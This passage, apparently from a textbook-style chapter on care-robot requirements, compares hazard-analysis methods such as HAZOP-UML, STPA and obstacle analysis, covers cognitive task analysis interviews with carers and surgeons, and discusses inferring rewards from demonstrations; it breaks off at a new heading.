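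The next row shows that the method can lead an analyst to the right situation and still fail if the analyst does not know how patients behave. The guide word "other than" prompted the analyst to consider a robot that has enough charge but wrongly judges that it does not, and so refuses to lift the patient. The analyst recorded that the patient would be confused, rated the severity "none" and made no recommendation. A nurse might have objected that a patient who needs the toilet will try to stand up alone.

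Guiochet reports results for the walking frame and for two mobile robots with arms that work beside people in factories. A different analyst studied each robot, and experts then reviewed the results. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time. These are the totals for conditions and messages, along with the final number of hazards:

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations given an interpretation | Hazards |
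|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot, first project | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Walking frame | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Factory robot, second project | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

The two factory robots were similar machines, but one analyst recorded something for 45% of the deviations and the other for only 6%. The second analyst still identified more hazards, so a long table is poor evidence that an analysis was thorough.

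For the walking frame, Guiochet also compared the results with a *preliminary hazard analysis*, in which a safety analyst and robotics experts had looked for hazards together in a workshop. The workshop found 6 of the 16 hazards, and HAZOP-UML found all 16. The ten that the workshop missed include the patient falling without an alarm, the robot shutting down during use, and the robot getting in the way of medical staff in an emergency. Two hazards came only from the conditions and two others only from the messages, so it was worth analysing both. A further analysis of the robot's operating modes found eight hazards, all already on the list.

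This is good evidence that going through every use of a robot finds hazards that a workshop misses. But it concerns one robot, and nobody had an independent list of its hazards, so both methods may have missed others. Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard. HAZOP-UML omits ordinary machine hazards such as electric shock, which existing standards cover, and its diagrams leave out conditions such as the light level. Wet floors and doorsteps do not appear in the walking frame's list of 16 hazards.

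### Commands that are unsafe in context

Nancy Leveson's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works. It has four steps. The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with arrows for commands and feedback. Next they identify the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. Finally they work out how those circumstances could arise and write constraints to prevent them.

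Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, applied STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. It is for women with little upper-body strength, such as some wheelchair users. Staff cannot hold them during the X-ray because of the radiation. After the imaging, the arms relax, and carers take over a few seconds later.

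The command to relax the arms makes a convenient illustration of the third step. STPA has four fixed categories of unsafe command:

| Category | How relaxing the arms could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Not given | The patient is in pain and ends the session, but the arms stay stiff |
| Given | The arms relax between two images while she is leaning on them |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The arms relax after the last image, before the carers have reached her |
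| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The arms stiffen again while a carer is helping her out |

The hazard in the "given" row can arise without any fault. MammoBot's initial requirements included making the arms less rigid for comfort after imaging or between steps, and a robot that met this requirement could let a weak patient slump.

For the "too early" row, the fourth step is to ask why the software might relax the arms before anyone has hold of the patient. In the initial process, the release depended on checks that no further adjustments or images were pending, which do not establish whether a carer is holding her. A suitable constraint would require the arms to keep supporting her until a carer confirms that she is secure.

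Stefanakos and colleagues combined STPA with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems that uses the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". They found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading what the system was doing, and that broken parts mattered less. They therefore wrote requirements that make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment, which is sensible for a machine that a patient may encounter only once every three years.

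It is less clear how much STPA finds that HAZOP would miss. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems with learned components. The *STPA Handbook*, the method's official guide, states that in every comparison STPA has found all the causes that older methods found, and more. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues point out in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023) that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

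Heikkilä and colleagues compared the two methods on driverless vehicles that move containers around a port among lorries, cyclists and people on foot. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, working from the same description of the system for about the same time. The methods led to mostly similar scenarios, largely because both use the terms "early" and "late". The comparison relied on the participants' experience rather than a count of hazards, and the teams had exchanged some ideas at the start. The study therefore cannot rule out a modest advantage for either method, but it does not support the handbook's sweeping claim.

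They did find that the methods rest on different assumptions. HAZOP identifies departures from the intended design and assumes that the design itself is safe, whereas STPA can expose a design that is dangerous even when it works as intended, as with the relaxing arms. STPA also requires more knowledge of the method and produces long texts that are hard to review quickly. Guiochet objects that treating people as "controllers" is unclear when a person and a robot are in physical contact. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024), about a robot that hands medicine to patients, notes that analysts have to adapt STPA to each task.

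STPA may fail because a box is missing from the control diagram. If the analysts draw the patient, the radiographer and the robot but forget the carers, no row of the analysis will cover whether the carers are ready. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very challenging to check that such a diagram contains everything it should, because it deliberately leaves out detail.

### What the robot meets outside its task

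In 2011 a team at Bristol Robotics Laboratory held six sessions to analyse a robot waiter with SHARD's guide words. The guide words helped the team identify many possible faults inside the robot, such as a gripper that does not close, but the team kept returning to the subject of the room. They could not judge how serious it would be for the robot to cross the room too fast without knowing whether it might hit a chair or a child.

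In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) distinguish a robot's *mission tasks*, such as fetching a drink, from its *non-mission tasks*, which it must do to exist in a place without causing harm. They suspect that non-mission tasks make up most of an autonomous robot's work. They also warn that guide words can seem so complete that manufacturers stop looking for other hazards.

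Their alternative, *Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis*, goes through the place where the robot will work. The analysts look for three classes of things:

- **Environmental features**, such as rooms, floor surfaces, doors, light and temperature.
- **Obstacles and simple objects**, which they sort by whether the robot's sensors perceive a point, a line, a surface or a volume.
- **Agents**, meaning people, animals, other robots and automatic machines.

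For each item, they record how the robot should interact with it, what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what would make the interaction safer. One of the authors applied this to a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The robot has wheels and cannot climb stairs, so the row for a staircase covers the risk that it might fail to notice the stairs, drive on, fall and hit somebody. The safety measures include a gate at the top, a sensor that points at the floor, a protective stop and training for users. The survey also listed full-length mirrors, spilt marbles and children who play with the robot, which would not appear in a description of a task such as guiding someone to lunch.

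Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the classification is logically complete, since everything in a room is either part of the background or an object, and every object has some shape. They acknowledge that people still have to think of what goes in the categories, so this is again relative completeness. They aim to help manufacturers show that they have identified all *reasonably foreseeable* hazards, not all hazards.

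The survey would probably have drawn attention to the cord of the desk lamp from the previous section, because the care-home list includes cables under "linear obstacles". It would also have included the pitcher as an object with volume. But each row deals with one item, so nothing would prompt the analyst to ask what happens when the cord runs through the pitcher's handle.

There is much less evidence for this method than for HAZOP-UML. In the first trial with outsiders, four people analysed the robot waiter for less than two hours. They needed help from the method's developers and left out a column they found hard to fill in. Another group studied a search-and-rescue robot and struggled because nobody present knew enough about rescue work. The care-home study, the most extensive, was the dissertation of one student, who drew up the list by brainstorming without surveying a care home. Dogramadzi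 and colleagues give no hazard counts for any of these trials. Harper and Caleb-Solly, in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, later described the method as still in development.

The idea still seems right to me within its limits, because it covers what the walking frame's list lacked. When it fails in practice, it will probably produce a list that could describe any care home. If a building's worksheet mentions nothing specific to that building, the analysts may not have visited it.

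### Negating the goals

In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier start instead from people's goals. In their *obstacle analysis*, the analyst negates each goal and asks what could make the negation true.

For the woman who lives alone, the goal might be that somebody reaches her within 30 minutes of a fall. Its negation is that she falls and nobody reaches her in that time. To find causes, the analyst looks for conditions the goal depends on. Somebody can reach her only if the robot detects the fall, the call gets through, the neighbour answers and the neighbour can get into the flat. Negating each condition gives four obstacles, and the analyst can analyse each one in the same way. The robot may not detect the fall because she is in the bathroom with the door shut, or because it mistakes her for someone resting on the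 floor.

In the notation from the start, with K for the domain assumptions and G for the goal, O is an obstacle if

O, K ⊢ not G

and O is consistent with K. The second condition excludes causes that K declares impossible. A set of obstacles is complete relative to K if K guarantees the goal whenever none of them occurs. For the four obstacles above, this means that K must also state that a neighbour who answers and can get in will arrive within 30 minutes.

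This gives obstacle analysis a definite stopping point, which guide words lack, but the result depends on K. Suppose K contains two of the domain assumptions from the first section, "the telephone network carries calls" and "the neighbour picks up". A network failure and an absent neighbour then contradict K, so the analyst has to discard both, and the analysis looks complete because the assumptions are too optimistic. The analyst can correct this by treating the assumptions as goals too and negating them, which reveals that a power cut can disable the telephone and that the neighbour can be on holiday.

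When the engineers find an obstacle, they can try to prevent it, make it rarer, limit the damage, give the job to someone else or weaken the goal. If the neighbour has no key, they can install a key safe. If she is away every August, the robot can call somebody else, or the family may have to accept a longer wait.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier applied the method to London's ambulance dispatch system. This is a demanding example, but it does not show how many hazards the method finds compared with HAZOP or STPA. The method also starts only from goals that somebody has stated. If nobody has said that the woman wants to keep her dignity while waiting for help, negating the stated goals will not reveal that the neighbour's teenage son might find her undressed on the bathroom floor, though a carer would probably have thought of that at once.

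## Recovering what experts know but do not say

An engineer asks an experienced carer how she helps someone up after a fall. "I make sure she's all right," the carer says, "and then I get her up with a chair." That answer would be enough for another carer, but to program a robot, the engineer also needs to know what "all right" looks like, what the carer does if the person is not all right, and where the chair goes.

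*Elicitation* means drawing requirements out of people by interview, observation, workshop or test case. For skilled work, the most developed methods belong to *cognitive task analysis*, a family of structured interviews and observations for recovering the cues and decisions behind what people do. *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis* (Yates and Feldon, 2011) identifies over 100 such methods and warns that people can misapply them because the usual classifications sort them by procedure rather than by what they produce. Many were developed to train people, so robot engineers have to adapt them.

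### Why experts leave things out

In the 1960s the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished three kinds, which call for different remedies.

People could put *relational* tacit knowledge into words, but they keep it secret, assume the listener already has it, or don't realise the listener needs it. The carer may not mention that she moves the bath mat first, because every carer she knows does the same. A good question will usually bring this out.

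*Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body. The carer feels through her hands when the woman is about to take her own weight. She may be able to say that she waits for this moment, but not describe how it feels well enough for anyone to copy her. Engineers may get further by measuring the forces, or by having the robot learn from what she does.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. It includes knowing when to look away while someone is undressed and whether to joke with a person who has just fallen. These norms differ between households, so an interview with one carer can recover only part of this knowledge.

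In 2013, Vincenzo Gervasi and colleagues applied such ideas to software requirements, distinguishing whether people can express a piece of knowledge from whether anyone has expressed it. When the carer does not mention something, an interviewer has to find out whether the carer is unable to express it or simply has not done so, because the omission alone does not show which.

Practice also makes experts omit steps when they describe a task. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) explain in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* that beginners know a task as facts they can recite, but after long practice it becomes a routine they perform quickly and largely without awareness. The steps blend together, and the expert can no longer list them all.

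Some knowledge stays out of documents because it looks unprofessional. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking at the buildings downtown. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. This knowledge was valuable but unsuited to an official procedure. Hoffman adds that people in complex jobs depart from the rules to get their work done. A carer whose employer forbids lifting may sometimes lift anyway, and she is unlikely to admit it to a stranger who is recording her unless she is promised confidentiality. If she admits it, the team still has to decide whether the robot should follow the rule or her practice.

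### How much surgeons leave out

The best measurements come from surgery, where researchers can count the steps of an operation. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) concerns the cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and then interviewed them. They also interviewed three other surgeons to help establish a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out a large part of it while teaching:

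| Type of step | Steps on the list | Omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained *how* to perform only 13% of the actions. In the interviews they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting. Prompting recovered about 11 steps per expert, but 15 were still missing.

Sullivan and colleagues had found something similar for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, demonstrating it to inexperienced doctors. The surgeons were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They named 46% to 61% of the 26 steps but explained how to perform only 26% to 50%, and they mentioned 25% to 43% of the 14 decisions. One decision was how hard to push without causing harm, and a robot's specification must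 contain limits of this kind.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compares ten trauma surgeons' descriptions of an emergency shunt procedure. Nine described it from memory without a structured interview, five of them with visual aids and instruments to hand. The nine omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The tenth, chosen at random, had a structured interview and gave a fuller and more accurate description.

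These samples are very small. Only one surgeon did the structured interview, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the surgeon. The lists are also a weak standard because they come from experts too. For colonoscopy, the researchers drew up the list from interviews with the same three surgeons whose teaching they then scored. If one surgeon uses a step that the other two don't need, those two appear to have omitted it. But a step that every expert forgets never reaches the list, so the true number of omissions may be higher than the measured number.

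All three studies found that experts left out most of the decisions, though the percentages for carers would probably differ. These omissions matter because a robot that copied the carer's actions without her decisions would help even a woman with a broken hip to her feet.

### An overview, then examples

The US Navy wanted interview methods that its course designers could learn quickly, so Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed the three described in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997). Interviewers often use them in the order below, but Militello stresses in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026) that the order is not fixed and that each can be used alone.

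The *task diagram* gives an overview in about 20 minutes. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which need the most thought. Our carer (whose answers here are invented) might list making the floor safe, finding out whether the woman is hurt, deciding whether she should get up, helping her up, and watching her afterwards. She marks the second and third as the hard ones. Her first answer had covered both only with the words "make sure she's all right".

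In the *knowledge audit*, the interviewer then asks for real examples of different aspects of expertise, such as noticing, improvising and distrusting equipment. For each one, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find the situation difficult. A fire commander told Militello and colleagues that when two rescuers searching a burning building cannot see, both stop, hold their breath and listen for victims, because a novice can mistake his own breathing for a victim's.

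With the carer, the audit could go like this:

| Question | Her answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever walked in and known at once what had happened? | "Her tea was stone cold, so she'd been on the floor for ages." | The robot should report when it last saw her on her feet. |
| What do you notice that a new carer would miss? | "Whether she moves both legs. New ones only look at her face." | A cue that a camera might detect |
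| Has equipment ever told you one thing and your judgment another? | "Her alarm showed she'd cancelled the call. She always cancels, she's embarrassed." | "If she cancels, she is fine" is a false domain assumption. |
| Have you ever had to change course halfway through? | "She went grey when she sat up, so I laid her down again." | A condition for stopping |

She mentioned none of this in her first answer, but it is still only one carer's belief. A clinician has to check, for example, how much moving both legs reveals about a hip.

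In the *simulation interview*, the expert works through a difficult invented case. For each event, she says what she would do, how she sees the situation, which cues she relies on and what mistakes a beginner might make. The simulation need not look realistic. Militello and colleagues found that paper and maps work well, as long as the case is challenging. The interviewer might tell the carer that the woman is lying in the kitchen, insists that she is fine and asks to be pulled up, while her son, late for work, waits on the telephone.

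Writing such a case is difficult and may itself require some cognitive task analysis first. Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, prepared one for transplant surgeons but had to drop the interview for lack of time. They note that surgeons' decisions depend on details such as who is assisting and what equipment is available, so a case that omits these can lead to purely hypothetical answers.

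Engineers without training in psychology can probably learn these methods. Militello reports a trial in which 23 graduate students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians after a six-hour workshop. Cognitive psychologists and experts in those jobs judged that the students had gathered relevant and accurate material about the thinking involved. However, these ratings were based on what the students had gathered, so they give little indication of what the students had missed.

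Analysts combine the results of several interviews in a *cognitive demands table*, which usually lists each difficult part of the task, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use. A robotics team could add a column for the sensor that would detect each cue. Blank cells in that column would show which of the carer's judgments the robot cannot yet make.

### One fall, gone through several times

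The knowledge audit collects many short examples, whereas the Critical Decision Method examines one real incident in depth, for up to two hours. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* says he developed the method in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco in a project with fire commanders. The incident should have required expert judgment, but it need not have been life-threatening. *Ambulance professionals' adaptations in prehospital services*, which uses a related technique, explains that "critical" refers to an event's effect on the outcome, not to how ill the patient was.

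The interviewer goes through the incident several times, looking for something different each time.

The interviewer asks about a recent fall that was hard to deal with and lets the carer tell the story. She says she arrived one morning, found the woman on the bathroom floor, chatted with her, got her onto a chair and rang her daughter.

The two of them write a **timeline** of what happened. The carer found the woman at 8.05 and had her on the chair by 8.20. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US health agency AHRQ, recommends including what the person thought and perceived as well as physical events.

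Hoffman's template has the interviewer go back over the timeline and ask for corrections and additions. In the carer's timeline, getting the woman onto the chair took three of the fifteen minutes. When the interviewer asks about the other twelve, the carer mentions sitting on the floor with her.

**Deepening.** The interviewer now asks about each event in turn, including what information the carer used, where she got it and how the case compared with typical ones. A good question about the twelve minutes is "What were you paying attention to while you sat there?" *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care*, which draws on interviews with midwives, recommends asking "what" rather than "why" because people are less inclined to justify themselves when asked "what". The carer was listening for whether the woman made sense and waiting to see if the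 woman would shift about to get comfortable, as people who are not badly hurt usually do.

**A beginner's mistake.** When asked what a new carer might have done, she says he would have pulled the woman up by her arms because she was begging him to.

From the carer's first answer alone, an engineer might have treated those twelve minutes as a delay and asked for a faster robot. The home-care robot cannot lift anyone, but the incident still changes its specification. While the woman waits for help, the robot should not encourage her to get up, and it can tell the neighbour whether she has been moving and talking sensibly. The interview also reveals an unwritten domain assumption that the neighbour knows not to pull her up, which is probably false until somebody tells the neighbour.

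According to Militello, new interviewers often have trouble getting the expert to recall a suitably challenging incident. They also struggle to establish the timeline before asking detailed questions, which can leave them with a jumbled account.

A more fundamental objection, raised by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, is that experts may not know why they did something and may make up a plausible reason. Hutton and Militello (2000), in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*, reply that verbal reports are no more or less problematic than any other method, but a made-up reason could still become a safety rule. Militello also cites research in which people recounted an incident in the same way three and five months later, but a false account can be just as stable as a true one. The cricothyrotomy study offers better support for verbal reports, because the steps that prompting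 recovered were on a list the researchers had made with other surgeons' help. Engineers can also test a cue directly, for example by showing carers clips of staged falls that differ only in whether the person moves her legs and seeing whether the carers' decisions change.

Researchers at a children's hospital in Cincinnati turned experts' cues into something they could test. As Militello recounts, they used the Critical Decision Method to interview 14 doctors, from interns to senior staff, about how they recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The interviews produced accounts of 23 incidents. One important cue was how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses it, which the doctors judged in different ways. Another was cold hands and feet. The hospital's training mannequins could not turn cold, so the team wrapped the mannequins' hands and feet in ice.

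Eighteen doctors then went through three simulated sepsis cases each and recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54. The experts' odds of recognising sepsis were 2.6 times the novices', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have had no advantage. Hospital staff reported that trainees who practised on the cases became better at recognising sepsis, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

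A robotics team would face the reverse of the mannequin problem. If the carer relies on cold hands as a cue and the gripper cannot measure temperature, the team has to add a sensor, find another cue or leave that judgment to a person.

### Watching the work

Experts sometimes find it easier to explain what they can see. In *video-cued recall*, they watch a recording of the work while an interviewer asks about particular moments. Sullivan and colleagues did this with the surgeons' own recordings. The whole analysis took about 30 hours, and they cite a general estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise captured.

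*Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) applies a similar method to heart bypass operations and identifies 137 cognitive processes. The nine experts were surgeons, anaesthetists and perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. One role's account of a shared task can leave out what the others are watching for. In the flat, the carer, the visiting nurse and the daughter may each watch for different signs that the woman is getting weaker.

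It would be unethical to film an old woman's bathroom in the hope that she falls. A team can instead stage a fall with a colleague on the floor, though the colleague will not be frightened or in pain. If the woman agrees, the team can also film an everyday task, such as getting from the bed to a chair.

Observing experts at work also helps to capture precautions they may not recall in an interview. Morozova and colleagues found that surgeons had difficulty recalling cases in which they had used their expertise to avoid a complication, because nothing memorable had happened. A carer who moves a trailing dressing gown cord before the woman stands up may likewise have forgotten it by lunchtime, but an engineer who is there will see her do it.

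But an engineer who only watches cannot see a decision to do nothing, or what the carer was ready to do if the woman slipped. It is best to ask soon afterwards about one particular moment, for example, "You stopped with your hand on the wardrobe. What had you noticed?" Health researchers seem to rely more on talking than on watching. The review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* covers 73 studies that used interviews and 27 that used observation.

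### Interviews for building robots

Interviewers preparing a training course can assume a lot, because the trainee already has hands, a sense of balance and a lifetime's experience of other people. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, adapt Applied Cognitive Task Analysis for learners that have none of these. In their *robot task analysis*, the task diagram also covers the physical and sensory parts of each step. They expect engineers to need a lot of job shadowing as well, because experts rarely mention their physical intuitions.

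Leahy and Siu also list 15 expectations that people commonly have of one another. Many come from psychological research on infants, who are still developing these expectations, and on people who do not share them. For example, people expect others to move smoothly and to look at what they are about to handle, and they take unusually fast movement as a sign of urgency. The engineers make a table with such expectations on one side and the robot's parts on the other, then consider each combination.

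For the home-care robot, the cell that pairs "fast movement means urgency" with "motion planner" deserves attention. If the robot races down the hall with a cardigan, the woman may think something is wrong. The team can slow the robot down or, if speed matters, explain in advance why it hurries. Carers are unlikely to mention this in an interview about dressing, because they don't run when they fetch clothes.

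The approach is sensible but unproven. Leahy and Siu illustrate the table with part of a self-driving car and do not claim to have found any new problem there. They believe the approach would save rounds of redesign, but leave testing this on real projects to future work.

Other researchers have adapted the knowledge audit to study how people and machines work together. Militello describes a version from the research organisation Mitre, which a later project used in monitoring objects in space. This version may help the home-care team decide when the robot should hand a task to the carer. The carer's account of working alone offers little guidance on that decision.

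Engineers can also draw on the expertise of roboticists. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) studied the conditions under which robots have to change their behaviour because design assumptions no longer hold, and grouped them under knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. They checked their analysis by consulting researchers whose work they had reviewed, surveying researchers and practitioners, and interviewing experts from industry and universities.

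People like these know that sensors contradict each other and that motors do not respond the same way every time, but they are unlikely to know about the cold tea. The six headings can still suggest questions for the carer. Under "mission", for instance, the engineer might ask her when she last had to abandon one job because another had become more important.

### Whom to ask, and how many

Years of service alone are a poor guide to expertise. Hoffman describes an expert as someone whose judgments are unusually accurate, whom colleagues regard highly and who can deal with rare, difficult cases. He recommends combining evidence from people's careers, their performance and their colleagues' opinions. For example, the ten interviewees in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support* had specialist certification, at least five years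 of full-time clinical work and a reputation as experts among their peers. Home carers may have no such certificate, so it's useful to ask several of them whom they would ring about a difficult case.

Recommendations for how many experts to interview vary widely. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four surgeons, following earlier advice that three to five experts are usually enough to cover a subject. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* typically calls for more than 15, though the number can depend on when new interviews stop adding information. It allows three to six months for the work.

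Interviewing more experts reduces the chance of missing a step. For a rough estimate, suppose that each expert mentions any given step with probability 0.44, the unprompted average from the cricothyrotomy study, and that experts forget steps independently. The chance that three experts all omit a step is then 0.56³, or about 18%, and with five experts it is about 5.5%. If prompting raises the probability of mentioning a step to 0.66, the chance that three experts all omit it is 0.34³, or about 4%. On these assumptions, three interviews with prompting would miss fewer steps on average than five without it.

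In practice, experts tend to leave out the same things. If every carer puts the brakes on the wheelchair without thinking, twenty carers may all fail to mention it. A carer in her second month may mention it, because she has only recently stopped having to remind herself to do it.

Experts who work together may also share habits. Morozova and colleagues found no contradictions among their four surgeons and suggest this may be because they all worked at the same Edinburgh hospital. For a robot that will be sold across the country, interviewing four carers from one agency is therefore not much better than interviewing one.

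### When experts disagree

In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (2023), Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthetists work through simulated emergencies and then interviewed them. The researchers analysed 64 of the interviews and found that individuals interpreted and managed the same case differently. Since the anaesthetists had faced the same events, they did not differ simply because each was remembering a different patient.

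When experts disagree, asking each of them what would change their mind is more useful than taking a vote or choosing something in between. Suppose one carer calls an ambulance whenever a client has hit her head, and another usually helps the client up first. Waiting half as long before calling is a compromise that neither would defend. But if asked what would change her mind, the second carer may say that she would also call at once if the client took blood thinners, which make a head injury more dangerous. She may never have cared for anyone who did. The apparent disagreement then becomes an exception that the specification should include, once a clinician has approved it.

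Sometimes the disagreement remains. If both carers understand the medical risk but one puts more weight on the woman's wish to stay out of hospital, more interviews with carers will not settle it. The team should record both positions and take them to the woman, her doctor and whoever is responsible for the service. Averaging the two positions into one requirement would hide the fact that somebody had made this choice.

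### People who are affected but are not experts

The woman has no training in care, but she knows what it is like to be helped. The carer may consider a morning successful because nobody fell, even though the woman remembers being left in her underwear while someone looked for a cardigan. Hoffman recommends interviewing "clients", the people who use what experts produce. For a tool that helps weather forecasters, these would include pilots. He suggests asking clients about times when they doubted what they received, needed something they were not given, or, most relevant to the woman, felt that they understood the subject better than the expert did.

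Asking about concrete incidents is as useful here as it is with experts. *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* describes 20-to-30-minute interviews with members of the public, based on the Critical Decision Method. Asking about a specific event can make people less likely to say what they think they ought to, and helps them avoid generic descriptions. For example, "Do you like being helped?" will probably get a polite yes, while "What happened the last time someone helped you in the bath?" may lead to a specific requirement, such as one about towels.

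The neighbour is worth interviewing too, because the specification relies on her to answer the telephone. She may say that she takes out her hearing aids at night. In the maternity study, the researchers similarly interviewed both the midwives who transferred patients and the obstetricians who received them.

### Signs of a failed interview

A long, friendly interview can still produce nothing that a robot could use. One sign of this is that the expert speaks only in the present tense. "You always check for injuries first" is a rule that the engineer could probably have found in the training manual, whereas "I saw that she was holding her wrist" is a memory of a specific event.

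Another sign is that the expert describes either nothing or everything as difficult. All four of the transplant surgeons said, in one way or another, that every step of the operation required a lot of thought. The researchers still identified two steps that all four had marked as challenging, but an interviewer who stops at "it's all hard" doesn't know where to look next. It is also suspicious if the expert never mentions a mistake, a doubt or a change of mind, because she may be protecting herself or a colleague. Militello, Salwei and colleagues had to overcome social norms that made their interviews less effective, so politeness can be an obstacle even when the interviewer does everything else correctly.

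The notes may also contain judgments without the cues behind them. "I could tell she wasn't right" is a good start, but the interviewer should then ask what the carer saw, heard or felt, and what would have looked different on a normal day. If the carer still cannot say, the notes should record this as an open problem, because a requirement such as "detect that user is unwell" leaves the programmer to work out how.

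Interviewers can spoil the evidence by suggesting the answer. If the engineer asks "So you check her pupils?" and the carer says yes, the notes should show that the engineer mentioned pupils first. A recording makes this easy to check.

The simplest way to test an interview is to compare the requirements, domain assumptions and hazard list from before and after it. If nothing has been added, removed or questioned, the carer may have confirmed that the team understood her work, but more often she will have told them only what they already knew how to ask about.

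## Learning unstated requirements from demonstrations, corrections and judged cases

A rehabilitation robot has to assist a patient but not over-assist, which Kress-Gazit and colleagues give as an example of a requirement that is hard to write down. A therapist helping a patient to walk again gives just enough support to keep the patient upright, but few therapists could put a number on "enough" in an interview. They can instead demonstrate it, correct a robot that gets it wrong, or watch a recording and point out where there was too much help. Engineers can try to infer the requirement from any of these.

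### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people supply a *reward*, which is a score for behaviour, and software finds the behaviour that earns the most. *Inverse reinforcement learning* goes the other way and looks for a reward that would explain what an expert does. Suppose the carer repeatedly carries soup from the kitchen to the table:

1. The engineers choose *features* that might matter, such as the length of the route and whether it passes close behind the woman's chair.
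2. They assume that the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features.
3. They assume that the carer usually picks good routes but sometimes errs, so that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(β × reward). A high β means few errors.
4. Software searches for the weights that make her actual routes most probable.
5. The robot plans its own routes with those weights, even in a flat the carer has never seen.

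If the carer walks 2 metres further to avoid passing behind the chair, she must consider passing behind it at least as bad as walking those 2 metres. But a penalty equivalent to 2, 20 or 200 metres of walking would produce the same detour. A robot that infers a penalty of 2 metres will squeeze behind the chair in a flat where the detour is 3 metres.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 2000. Even a reward of zero for everything fits the expert's choices, because it makes all routes equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all the weights does not change which route is best. Watching an expert who always chooses perfectly in enough different flats would determine the size of the detour penalty.

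Armstrong and Mindermann identify an ambiguity that more observation cannot remove. Behaviour depends on what a person wants and on how she chooses actions to get it, and an observer can see neither. A carer may want the woman in her care to be safe and choose sensible means, or want her scalded and always choose the worst possible means of doing it. Both accounts predict the same movements in every flat. Preferring simpler accounts does not rule out the second, because it differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the choice of means. An even simpler account is that the carer wants nothing and just follows a routine. Observers therefore have to assume something about her that they cannot learn by watching.

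It is reasonable to assume that the carer is trying to help and mostly succeeds, which rules out the possibility that she is a poisoner who keeps failing. Her ordinary lapses cause more trouble. If she skips washing her hands whenever she is late, software that treats her as nearly rational will infer that clean hands matter less when time is short.

Experts also have limited attention. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the teacher was concentrating on the cup. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had the robot look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, name them, and ask the teacher to demonstrate again with those features in mind.

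In a test of such requests, 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Before each set of three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it slightly worse. Part of this difference came from the analysis, which gave the named feature extra weight only where the robot had named it. When the same weighting was used for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. People did change what they attended to, and those who had only watched the robot often misjudged what it had got wrong. The experimenters also made sure that the robot always named the right feature, which nobody can guarantee in a home.

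### The stated reward as evidence

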